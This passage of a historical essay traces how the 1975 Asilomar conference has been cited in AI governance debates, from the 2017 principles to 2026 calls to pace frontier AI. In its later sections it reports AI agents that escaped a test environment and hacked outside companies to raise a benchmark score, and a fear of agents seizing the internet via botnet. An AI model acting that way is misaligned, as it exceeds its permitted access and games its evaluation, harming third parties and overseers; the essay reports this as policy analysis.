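A 90% rule favours general statements, because they give people less to object to. Principle 19, on "capability caution", says that since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Two computer scientists who signed the principles drew opposite lessons from it. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the sentence but said it bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume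 that AI would become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that.

Principle 18, on weapons, is also weaker than the ban many researchers had called for in July 2015. It says only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided".

A text can be detailed and still win wide agreement, as in 1975, when participants approved detailed safeguards with only a few dissenting. But they wanted to end a moratorium, whereas nobody in 2017 needed a vote to resume work. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the 2017 organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals"; they did not claim to be writing rules.

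In their published accounts of the programme and the drafting, the organisers give no reason for choosing Asilomar and do not mention the 1975 conference. They must have known about the association, because Horvitz and Selman were on the scientific committee and had written about the site's symbolism in 2009. It is less clear whether the organisers wanted the comparison in 2017 or simply liked the venue, which the 2009 chairs said was their main reason for choosing it.

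### One name for a halt and for a list of principles

People in AI soon used the place name for their own meeting. The institute's account of the drafting opens with the words "The Asilomar Conference", referring to the 2017 event, although the biologists' 1975 summary statement has the same phrase in its title. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) reported that month on the "Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference". Tegmark spoke of "our Asilomar conference" in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*.

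The events behind these uses of the name had little in common:

| Meeting | Attendance | Halt to research beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, February 1975 | 155 | Yes, requested seven months earlier | Four levels of containment, with three kinds of experiment still barred |
| Asilomar, February 2009 | 19 in the group photograph | No | An interim report recommending further research and public reassurance |
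| San Juan, January 2015 | About 80 | No | An open letter and a list of research priorities |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | About 160 | No | 23 voluntary principles |

None of the three AI events was an Asilomar by Henry Greely's definition, because no call for a moratorium preceded them. Blue and Hogan nevertheless see strong similarities between the institute's work and the 1975 model: an invitation-only conference, a set of guiding principles, and calls for a temporary pause while experts develop rules. But the order was different from the 1970s. The institute published its principles first and called for a pause six years later, in a 2023 open letter that cited them.

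This matters when somebody says that AI needs an Asilomar, or has already had one. Someone thinking of the biologists may be asking researchers to stop certain work until they have agreed on safeguards. To make those safeguards binding, an institution would need some power over laboratories, as the NIH had through its funding. Someone thinking of the 2017 conference may only want experts to meet and publish a statement of values. A company could accept this second proposal without delaying any experiments, and could cite that conference as proof that the field had already acted.

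The surrounding words usually show which event a writer means. "Moratorium" or "recombinant DNA" points to 1975, and "principles" nearly always points to 2017. "The Asilomar conference" without a date could mean either, and a reader who assumes the wrong one will misjudge how much the writer is asking for.

### The California resolutions

California's legislators used the name only in its newer sense. In April 2018, State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in support of the principles. He said in Techwire's *Kiley*, an interview about the proposal, that legislators had considered AI only in a "fairly limited and narrow way", and that coming advances would affect almost every area of policy. California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August.

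The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) does not mention the 1975 Asilomar conference. Its history begins in January 2017, when AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers "met in Asilomar, California". It reproduces all 23 principles and notes that more than 1,200 leading AI researchers had endorsed them. The Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy on it. The resolution creates no duties, provides no funding and assigns no tasks to any agency.

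In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute welcomed the vote and added the Legislature to its list of endorsers, which already included research leaders at DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI. California's legislators copied the AI principles word for word and endorsed them, but did not turn them into rules, as the NIH had done with the earlier Asilomar recommendations in 1976.

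Another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, tried to repeat the endorsement in June 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention. His resolution, ACR 96, was almost identical to Kiley's, but the number of signatories had grown to 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. It also traced the principles to January 2017 and did not mention the 1975 conference.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), states that the principles "were first developed in Asilomar, California in 2017" and relays Hoover's acknowledgement that they are not legally binding. It overstates what the principles demand by describing them as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. The principles call for broadly shared prosperity, but they do not mention profits or say what a company should do when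 safety costs money.

The Assembly adopted ACR 96 on 14 August 2023 by 74 votes to none. According to the bill history in California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later, and it went no further. (The entry for *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, wrongly lists it as enacted.)

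On the day ACR 96 went to that committee, the state filed another AI resolution, which both houses had passed. The California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023) committed legislators to examining and implementing the principles in the Biden White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". This went a little further than the 2018 endorsement because it committed them to applying those principles in their own legislation on automated systems.

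## Katja Grace's 2015 test of the comparison

The organisers and legislators who used the Asilomar name for AI paid little attention to what the biologists had done. Katja Grace had examined their work closely in 2015. She was then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the safety of advanced AI. She also surveyed AI researchers on when they expected superhuman AI, and discusses that work in the AXRP podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021).

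People sometimes cited the 1975 conference as an example of scientists spotting a new technology's dangers early and acting in time. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the study, the institute wanted to find out whether that story was true and what people preparing for risks from AI might learn from it.

### Six reasons for pessimism

Grace began with a case against AI safety work. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, had told her which features made such work look unpromising to him. She settled on six:

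- **Novelty:** the predicted event is unlike problems people have seen before.
- **Low scientific concern:** credible, highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
- **Complex prediction:** the prediction is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
- **Specificity of solution:** the response has little value unless the predicted problem is real.
- **Low feedback:** people get one attempt, with few chances to learn and adjust.
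- **Early action:** people begin to act at least fifteen years before they expect the event.

Very few successful efforts seemed to have these features. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a page from the same project, gives two possible explanations. People may seldom attempt such efforts, in which case the shortage of successes means little. Or they may attempt them and usually fail, which would justify pessimism about AI safety. A past success with all six features would at least show that success was possible, so Grace checked the 1975 conference for each one.

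### How the 1975 conference measured up

The organisms that worried the biologists would be new, and some would have no close relatives in the environment. Laboratories would also make them from an unusual mix of ingredients, such as cancer viruses and gut bacteria, so the fact that most natural organisms are harmless was only limited reassurance. But people had faced similar problems when they moved species between continents and studied mutant microbes, which were usually feeble. They could also still use gloves, quarantine and hospitals against a new disease. Grace judged the risks novel, but probably less novel than those of AI. People feared that AI could lead to outcomes such as total unemployment or government by non-humans, and they had no obvious policies ready.

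The two cases differed more clearly in how concerned scientists were. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list of people who signed the 1974 letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Three of the five organisers of the 1975 conference won Nobel Prizes. Some eminent scientists disagreed with the organisers, including Stanley Cohen, who voted against them at the end and recalled only James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, voting with him. Even so, Grace concluded that worry about recombinant DNA had stronger support among leading practitioners than worry about AI, where researchers were "rarely the people leading action". Her description of AI researchers was already slightly out of date in July 2015. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had led the 2009 panel, and many AI researchers had signed the Puerto Rico letter that January, although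 it called only for more research.

The biologists' predictions were also complicated. They had no record of accidents with recombinant organisms, so they argued from general principles and imagined scenarios. Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School argued from natural selection that only laboratory workers were at risk, because organisms exchange DNA all the time and any combination with an advantage in the wild would already be common.

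Another scientist, Roy Curtiss, worried about giving *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose. If these bacteria settled in the human gut, they would break down the roughage in people's food, and bowel diseases, including cancer, might become more common. A colleague replied that people in countries short of food might have more to eat if they could digest cellulose. Judging such arguments took expertise in several fields, which most participants probably lacked. Grace found that the risks were not obviously simpler or more complex to assess than those from AI.

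The fourth feature is how narrow the response was. The moratorium slowed promising research and had no evident use unless the danger was real. The physical precautions were more broadly useful because they improved the habits of biochemists new to the field, who were used to sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring bacterial cultures down the drain. Grace therefore called the response mostly narrow, with laboratory safety as the major exception. She found it hard to compare with AI safety work, which varies in how narrow it is. Some of it, such as basic research on decision theory, would be fairly valuable even if AI posed no danger, but plans for containing a dangerous system would not be.

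In both cases, learning from mistakes could do too much harm, since nobody can recall a germ once it has spread. People can sometimes get feedback on such a problem by tracking something closely tied to it. If they fear that climate change will halt an ocean current, for instance, they can measure carbon dioxide and see whether their efforts are working long before the current slows. Grace found no strong equivalent for recombinant DNA or AI.

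The largest mismatch was in timing. The biologists were deciding about experiments they could already do, and some had paused work. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered them discussing gene therapy and improved crops, but as future benefits. Maxine Singer wrote in 1978 that predicting when science would reach particular goals was "a foolish exercise doomed to failure".

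Some evidence suggested that the conference had also considered more distant risks. The 1975 summary statement warned of serious problems "in the longer term" if industry, medicine or agriculture used the technique on a large scale. But Eli Lilly, a major producer of insulin, had already sent a representative to the conference, and clinical trials of recombinant human insulin began in 1980. One working group also called for a treaty against military uses, a subject the organisers had kept off the agenda. Grace found no preparation for a risk fifteen years away, and called the risks the conference addressed "overwhelmingly immediate".

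The wider project found a closer match in the physicist Leo Szilárd. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw that it could be used in explosives, and in 1936 got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Most other scientists showed little interest for at least five years. He may well have expected nuclear weapons to take fifteen years or more, though they took eleven. AI Impacts lists his patent, but not the 1975 conference, among its examples of early action. However, it assesses only how well the examples fit the six features, so Szilárd's case is not yet the example of success that Grace was looking for.

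### Was the conference a success?

The 1975 case could encourage people working on AI only if it had gone well, and Grace divided the question of whether it had succeeded into several narrower ones. She first asked whether the scientists had predicted correctly. The feared organisms never appeared, but a small chance of a disaster can justify precautions. Berg told her that the members of his committee had mostly thought there was little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk".

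Scientists still disagreed about whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace gave these later opinions little weight, because biologists had made many discoveries in the forty years since 1975 but had not necessarily become better at judging risk. She tentatively sided with the apparent majority at the time of Asilomar, who had thought the danger worth acting on.

The biologists met nearly all their short-term aims. Researchers kept to the moratorium, the conference agreed on recommendations, microbiologists developed weakened bacteria, and the NIH adopted guidelines that it later relaxed. Berg thought companies followed the guidelines because their neighbours would have picketed and closed any laboratory known to ignore them. Grace cautioned that this record was perhaps to be expected, since she had looked back and chosen which actions to assess based on their importance.

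Grace also considered side effects, including better laboratory safety, which was a clear gain. Baltimore thought that concern about engineered germs had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which he considered more promising as weapons. The scientists benefited from avoiding legislation, but Grace left open whether society did too.

### If the organisms had been dangerous

Grace asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, which is the study's most useful question for AI. She imagined organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an escape. If each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm by reducing escapes from twelve a year to six. If the first escape devastates civilisation, they only delay the disaster by an average of one month, from one month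 to two.

That gain is small. If escapes happen at random at these average rates, the chance of a year without one is about 6 in a million without the procedures and about 1 in 400 with them. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any escape for a century, laboratories would have to make escapes about 120,000 times rarer than one a month.

This result depends on escapes being frequent. If the chance of a catastrophic escape over the whole period of research were only 2%, halving the escape rate would reduce that chance to about 1%, which would be well worth doing. The value of the 1975 precautions in a more dangerous world therefore depends partly on how often organisms escaped. Grace suggested investigating escapes of harmless organisms after the conference, but did not attempt it herself.

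Grace found that one precaution was weaker than its designers believed. The easiest way to disable *E. coli* was to remove a gene it needed to make an essential substance, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But wild *E. coli* in sewers and in people's guts still make the substance and release it when they break open. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that when he and his colleagues broke open wild bacteria in the presence of disabled strains, the disabled strains survived.

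Grace then considered what would have happened if the experiments had looked more dangerous to the scientists. They could have moved many experiments to a higher level of containment or added them to the list of barred experiments. It was less clear that they could have stopped most of the field, because many scientists wanted to get on with their work and feared outside regulation, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever restrict scientific inquiry.

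Self-interest also affected how the scientists saw the risks. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Even Robert Pollack, who had persuaded Berg to reconsider, said he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had been using the technique himself. Grace thought it uncertain whether concern for the public would have prevailed given a moderate risk without strong evidence.

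### Conditions that helped the biologists

The biologists also had practical advantages. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research money at the time, so almost every academic laboratory had to follow its guidelines. The astronomer Martin Rees thought voluntary agreement would be much harder to reach in a larger field with stronger commercial pressures. Berg, by contrast, thought commerce later saved the research, because members of Congress lost interest in prohibiting it once Genentech, an early biotechnology company, had started up and sold shares.

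The new methods had completely surprised Baltimore, and Grace found no sign that anyone had worked on their specific risks years in advance. Existing debates about bioethics and the responsibilities of scientists probably helped, but nobody had applied them to recombinant DNA. The case showed that scientists could respond quickly to an immediate risk, but it gave little direct support to people trying to prepare for AI decades ahead.

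### Interviews, histories and their limits

Endnotes take up more than half of the study's 67 pages. Many contain long quotations, so readers can check Grace's reasoning against the evidence. For the events of the 1970s, she interviewed Berg and Baltimore, who had organised the conference, and Church, who had not attended but had been in the field since around that time. She also used letters, recorded interviews and published histories, above all Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

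The organisers may have remembered their own conference favourably, and they were recalling it forty years later. Grace also included critics, such as Herbert Boyer, who called the conference "a nightmare". Her finding about timing rests partly on documents from the period, not only on Berg's and Baltimore's memories.

MIRI acknowledged that nobody had independently checked the report's conclusions, and it contains at least one mistake. Grace writes that the moratorium delayed three types of experiment, but the 1974 letter asked scientists to defer only two, as she states in an endnote. She described the judgements about lessons for other fields as subjective, and noted that one case adds only "one data point".

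*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policymakers on the debate about superintelligent machines, cited Grace for the similarities between the two cases and noted the difference in timing. But it went further than her study by claiming that the biologists' safety measures had "proved effective". Grace had found it unclear whether they would have averted a serious danger. The report also wrongly said that the 1975 conference had called for the moratorium.

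### The comparison in 2026

Two of the six verdicts depended on facts about AI that have since changed. The first was the lack of concern among leading scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, they and others called for emergency preparedness against catastrophic AI risks, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In July 2025, Hinton and Yao joined another meeting in Shanghai about misalignment, the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. They urged international cooperation, according to IDAIS's list of these meetings, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

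Grace's observation that few leading AI researchers were taking the initiative no longer holds. These statements do not show what most researchers think, but the biologists were divided too. A more important difference is that the 1974 signatories deferred experiments in their own laboratories, which was a greater sacrifice than calling for cooperation.

Expectations about timing have also changed, though less uniformly. In 2016 Eden wrote that human-level AI was not expected within fifteen years, or before about 2031. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 among its experts. That figure assumes AGI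 arrives before 2100 and uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Under Grace's fifteen-year standard, safety work begun in 2026 counts as early only if people expect the danger in 2041 or later. Such work still qualifies on the experts' median date but no longer does on the Metaculus dates. The work Grace considered in 2015 is still an example of early action, because the people doing it expected the danger to be far off.

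AI now looks more like recombinant DNA did in 1975 on both points. By Berger's reasoning, this should make AI safety work look somewhat more promising than it did when Grace wrote. Her doubts about whether the biologists could have stopped their field are also more relevant as a result. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, worldwide. The biologists had deferred two types of experiment for seven months. Grace warned in 2015 that such limited successes were probably not very informative about a complete halt, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

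## What AI researchers and company leaders meant by it

People who build or study AI have variously asked for a halt to some of the work, a meeting, shared norms, or simply trust that their field can govern itself. The 1975 conference could serve as a precedent for any of these, but researchers are not always the ones who bring it up. In an article of about 2015 in the magazine Nautilus, Brian Gallagher described the fear that once surrounded recombinant DNA and the precautions biologists took. He then quoted Nate Soares of MIRI on how to give an AI system good values and preserve them while it improves itself. Soares wanted "every available precaution", but none of the quoted passages mentions recombinant DNA. The comparison was Gallagher's own, though a reader could easily attribute it to Soares.

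Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman compared AI with recombinant DNA research in 2009 and 2015, and much of their comparison was about how the two fields differ. By 2023, some of their colleagues were asking for more than Horvitz and Selman had, and were citing other precedents.

### Stuart Russell's precedents

That spring Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he didn't think companies should scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it". The signatories of the 1974 letter had similarly wanted certain work to wait until scientists had assessed the danger. In May many leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". They did not propose a way to reduce the risk.

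In July the computer scientist Stuart Russell did propose one, to a US Senate subcommittee. He had attended the 2017 conference at Asilomar, but Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, mentions neither that meeting nor the one in 1975. His written testimony lists several sets of principles that regulators had built on, including those of a European Union expert group, and leaves out the Asilomar AI Principles. He took his precedents mainly from regulated industries, international bodies and nuclear physics:

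| Precedent | What Russell used it to argue |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches | Providers should have to show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it |
| Restaurants | Licensing need not be onerous: a US restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 open each year |
| Auditors, notaries and testing companies | Independent institutions can keep information honest |
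| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nuclear safety | Governments can reach international agreement when they share an interest |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Countries could pool resources for AI safety research |
| Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilárd | People should prepare early, because experts can badly underestimate how soon a breakthrough will come |

The last of these is a story from 1933, when Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilárd read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Katja Grace's project had also cited Szilárd as an example of early action. For Russell's purpose, he is a better example than the biologists, who were responding to experiments they could already do.

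Most of Russell's industrial examples involve an outside authority that can keep a product off the market. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, wrote the first rules themselves, and the NIH then applied its own version through research funding. Russell had little faith in voluntary promises. Major AI companies had announced commitments four days before the hearing, and he pointed out that these listed several forms of unacceptable behaviour but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

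His testimony also suggests why the biologists' method would be hard to copy. The 1975 statement sorted experiments by their estimated risk and matched containment to each level. Russell said that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threatened human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might be developed into them. Developers train modern systems by making enormous numbers of small adjustments to billions of parameters, and cannot explain how the resulting systems work internally. Biologists in 1975 were also uncertain, but they could say which species a piece of DNA came from and which organism would carry it.

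Russell therefore proposed rules about what a system does. A company would have to withdraw any system that copied itself or broke into other computers, and might also pay a fine. The company would need a proven way to shut down the system and every copy. He called such requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

One of Russell's longer-term ideas resembles biological containment, though he did not draw the parallel. Biologists weakened their bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. Russell wanted to change the machines outside instead, so that computers would check each piece of software before running it and refuse any that lacked proof of safety. This might be feasible because only a few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips. He acknowledged that the change would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users".

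### An appeal to 1975 on behalf of scientists who use AI

One group explicitly invoked the 1975 conference while making a much milder request. In the summer of 2023, Marcia McNutt, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and two partners invited just over two dozen experts to discuss how AI was changing scientific research. The experts, including Horvitz, met online that November and in person the following February at Sunnylands, in Rancho Mirage, California.

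These meetings led to a book, *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*. In its introduction, Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025) wrote that the 1975 conference had "confirmed the importance of transparency and self-regulation" among scientists working on gene splicing. They credited the conference with leading to the NIH's safety framework and placed it beside the Belmont Report of 1979, whose ethical principles led research institutions to set up review boards for experiments on people. In their view, both cases showed that scientists had developed a range of ways to advance a new technology while protecting the public.

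They were asking for shared norms and some trust in the scientific community's record. Their account of 1975 does not mention the moratorium. The word "transparency" also somewhat overstates how open the conference was. Journalists were there, but attendance was by invitation only.

The group's statement, which 24 authors published in May 2024, asked researchers to follow five principles:

- disclose the use of AI and give proper attribution;
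- verify AI-generated content and analyses;
- document AI-generated data;
- focus on ethics and equity;
- keep up continuous monitoring, oversight and public engagement.

The authors also wanted the Academies to set up a council to provide regularly updated guidance. Their recommendations concerned scientists who use AI in their research, and following the principles would not affect how quickly companies trained new models. The 1974 signatories had asked researchers to put off experiments, whereas the Sunnylands authors welcomed advances from AI and wanted them to continue responsibly.

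The book's editors had drawn a lesson from the 1970s about scientists regulating themselves. In the same book, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser used that history differently. They examined the decade's biotechnology safeguards alongside early nuclear weapons and forensic technologies, and concluded in a digest of their chapter that AI "needs ongoing and meaningful democratic oversight".

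### What the organisers of 1975 said about AI

David Baltimore, one of the five organisers of the 1975 conference, gave a presentation to the Sunnylands group. He also wrote a chapter of the book with Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. They based their argument on the three international summits on human genome editing, held in 2015, 2018 and 2023, rather than on the 1975 conference.

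At the end of the first summit, the organising committee declared that it would be "irresponsible" to make heritable changes to human genomes in the clinic until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee also required regulatory oversight.

When Baltimore and Lovell-Badge arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit, they learned that He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls. The committee had invited him to speak without knowing about the experiment. Some of its members questioned him and concluded that he had acted irresponsibly, but they kept him on the programme for the sake of openness. Baltimore, who chaired the committee, spoke straight after him. He called the experiment irresponsible and said, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

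The committee's 2015 statement had failed to stop He, but Baltimore and Lovell-Badge thought it was still useful because it gave the committee an agreed standard for judging him, and later committees could revise it. The 2018 statement said it was time to define a rigorous path towards clinical trials, and the 2023 statement said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The two scientists knew of no further attempts, but were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

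Their advice on AI was correspondingly modest. They wrote that "more stringent governance may be necessary", and that in the meantime it was appropriate for leaders of the scientific community to propose guiding principles for developing and using AI in research. Baltimore, who had seen one scientist ignore a widely publicised statement, offered principles as a provisional measure. Their advice is more cautious than the editors' introduction, which presents self-regulation mainly through its successes.

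Paul Berg had been just as restrained in 2009, when he advised AI researchers only to engage the public early. On these occasions, neither man told AI researchers to repeat what the biologists had done in 1974.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The requests became more urgent in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. They had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society would have time to adapt to the new capabilities.

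A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the following day it had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). It had 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his colleague Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence.

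They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that companies under intense competitive pressure were starting to automate AI research itself. The letter is similar in some ways to the one the biologists published in 1974, though its central request makes no historical comparison. In both cases, people who did the work raised the alarm themselves and wanted a public body to help manage the danger.

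The 1974 letter also asked for an advisory committee and an international meeting, but its signatories deferred experiments without waiting for either. The 2026 signatories asked for preparations first, and employees who signed in July could carry on with the same work in August. The blogger thezvi, who strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare mechanisms for future coordination and were not calling for an immediate change of pace.

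There was a practical reason for this caution. A biologist who stopped cloning tumour-virus DNA might lose a discovery to a rival, but an AI company that slows down alone might also lose customers and investors, and its rivals would still build the systems it was worried about. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but fears that the other will exploit its restraint. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

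### Amodei's plan and its precedents

In September, Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the OpenAI incident had shown what a group of agents might do when it pursued a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The biologists had based their 1974 request on potential risk, since none of the organisms they feared had escaped. Amodei could point to an actual escape, although the catastrophe he feared had not happened.

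His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
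3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei introduced this plan without mentioning the 1975 conference. For the first step he cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he also used the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated caps on nuclear missiles, as the model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had also cited an arms control agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, as an example of verification, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The company added that such verification systems had taken decades to build,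 and said, "We don't have that long."

Amodei wanted companies to be able to trust a competitor's promise because someone independent had checked it. The banking and nuclear precedents suit that aim better than the 1975 conference does, because banks have reasons to hide risks from their regulators and nuclear powers have reasons to cheat on each other. The 1974 letter provided for no inspections, and its signatories relied on their colleagues' goodwill.

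Missile treaties have an important weakness as a model, however. Satellites can count missiles, but as The New Indian Express pointed out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside a company could help, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

Amodei discussed an earlier proposal to halt AI research. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them to solve the problems of later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He judged any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it to study current models and make them safer.

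Amodei could have cited the biologists' moratorium as a delay that people used productively. During those seven months working groups assessed the hazards, and at the conference scientists planned the weakened bacteria that would let some experiments resume. But he was not asking for a moratorium. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His proposal is closer to the outcome of the 1975 conference, which Berg later described as letting research proceed "under a yellow light". The biologists had stopped first, however, and they attached detailed laboratory requirements to each class of experiment.

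Amodei came closest to the biologists' idea of self-governance when he wrote that, because passing laws takes time, AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Both men had been at Asilomar in January 2017, when participants endorsed the principle that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In 2026 Amodei wanted outside evaluators to verify such cooperation.

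TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a key part of pacing was to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". He thought a global agreement to pause was unlikely. The 1974 signatories addressed scientists throughout the world and did not make their restraint depend on any country's lead.

In November Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He began by recalling his early career as a biologist, but to explain his hopes for medicine, not to introduce the events of 1975. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace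 of development. Amodei was thus asking legislators to restrict his own industry, whereas Berg had counted the absence of restrictive national legislation among the achievements of 1975.

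## What journalists and commentators meant by it

Journalists and columnists invoked the 1975 conference in two waves of writing about AI. The first followed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the second followed the company leaders' September 2026 calls for a slower pace. Some writers treated the conference as an example to copy, others as proof that restraint is possible or as a standard that AI fails to meet.

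These uses need different evidence. A writer who wants AI companies to copy the biologists has to show that the same steps would work for companies. A writer who claims only that restraint is possible needs just one genuine case. A writer who thinks AI falls short has to identify a difference that helps explain why the biologists succeeded.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. By early May, more than 27,500 people had signed.

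The word "Asilomar" appears in the letter only in the name of the 2017 principles. The opening paragraph quotes one of them, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and says that nobody is doing so. Near the end, the letter says that society has paused other dangerous technologies, and a note gives four examples: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which includes experiments that give viruses new abilities) and eugenics. Neither the letter nor its notes mention recombinant DNA or 1975.

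This omission is strange because the 1974 moratorium resembles the letter's request more closely than most of these examples do. The biologists stopped certain experiments for seven months, prepared safety rules and then resumed. Scientists condemned human reproductive cloning, but Henry Greely could recall no formal call for a halt. Leading biologists did ask for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, and He Jiankui broke it. Eugenics was never research that scientists paused until they could do it safely. The institute may have preferred cases in which society had rejected a technology outright, since recombinant DNA research soon restarted and grew into an industry. At least one prominent signatory, Bart Selman, knew the precedent well and had compared AI with recombinant DNA in his 2015 slides.

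### How reporters added the biologists

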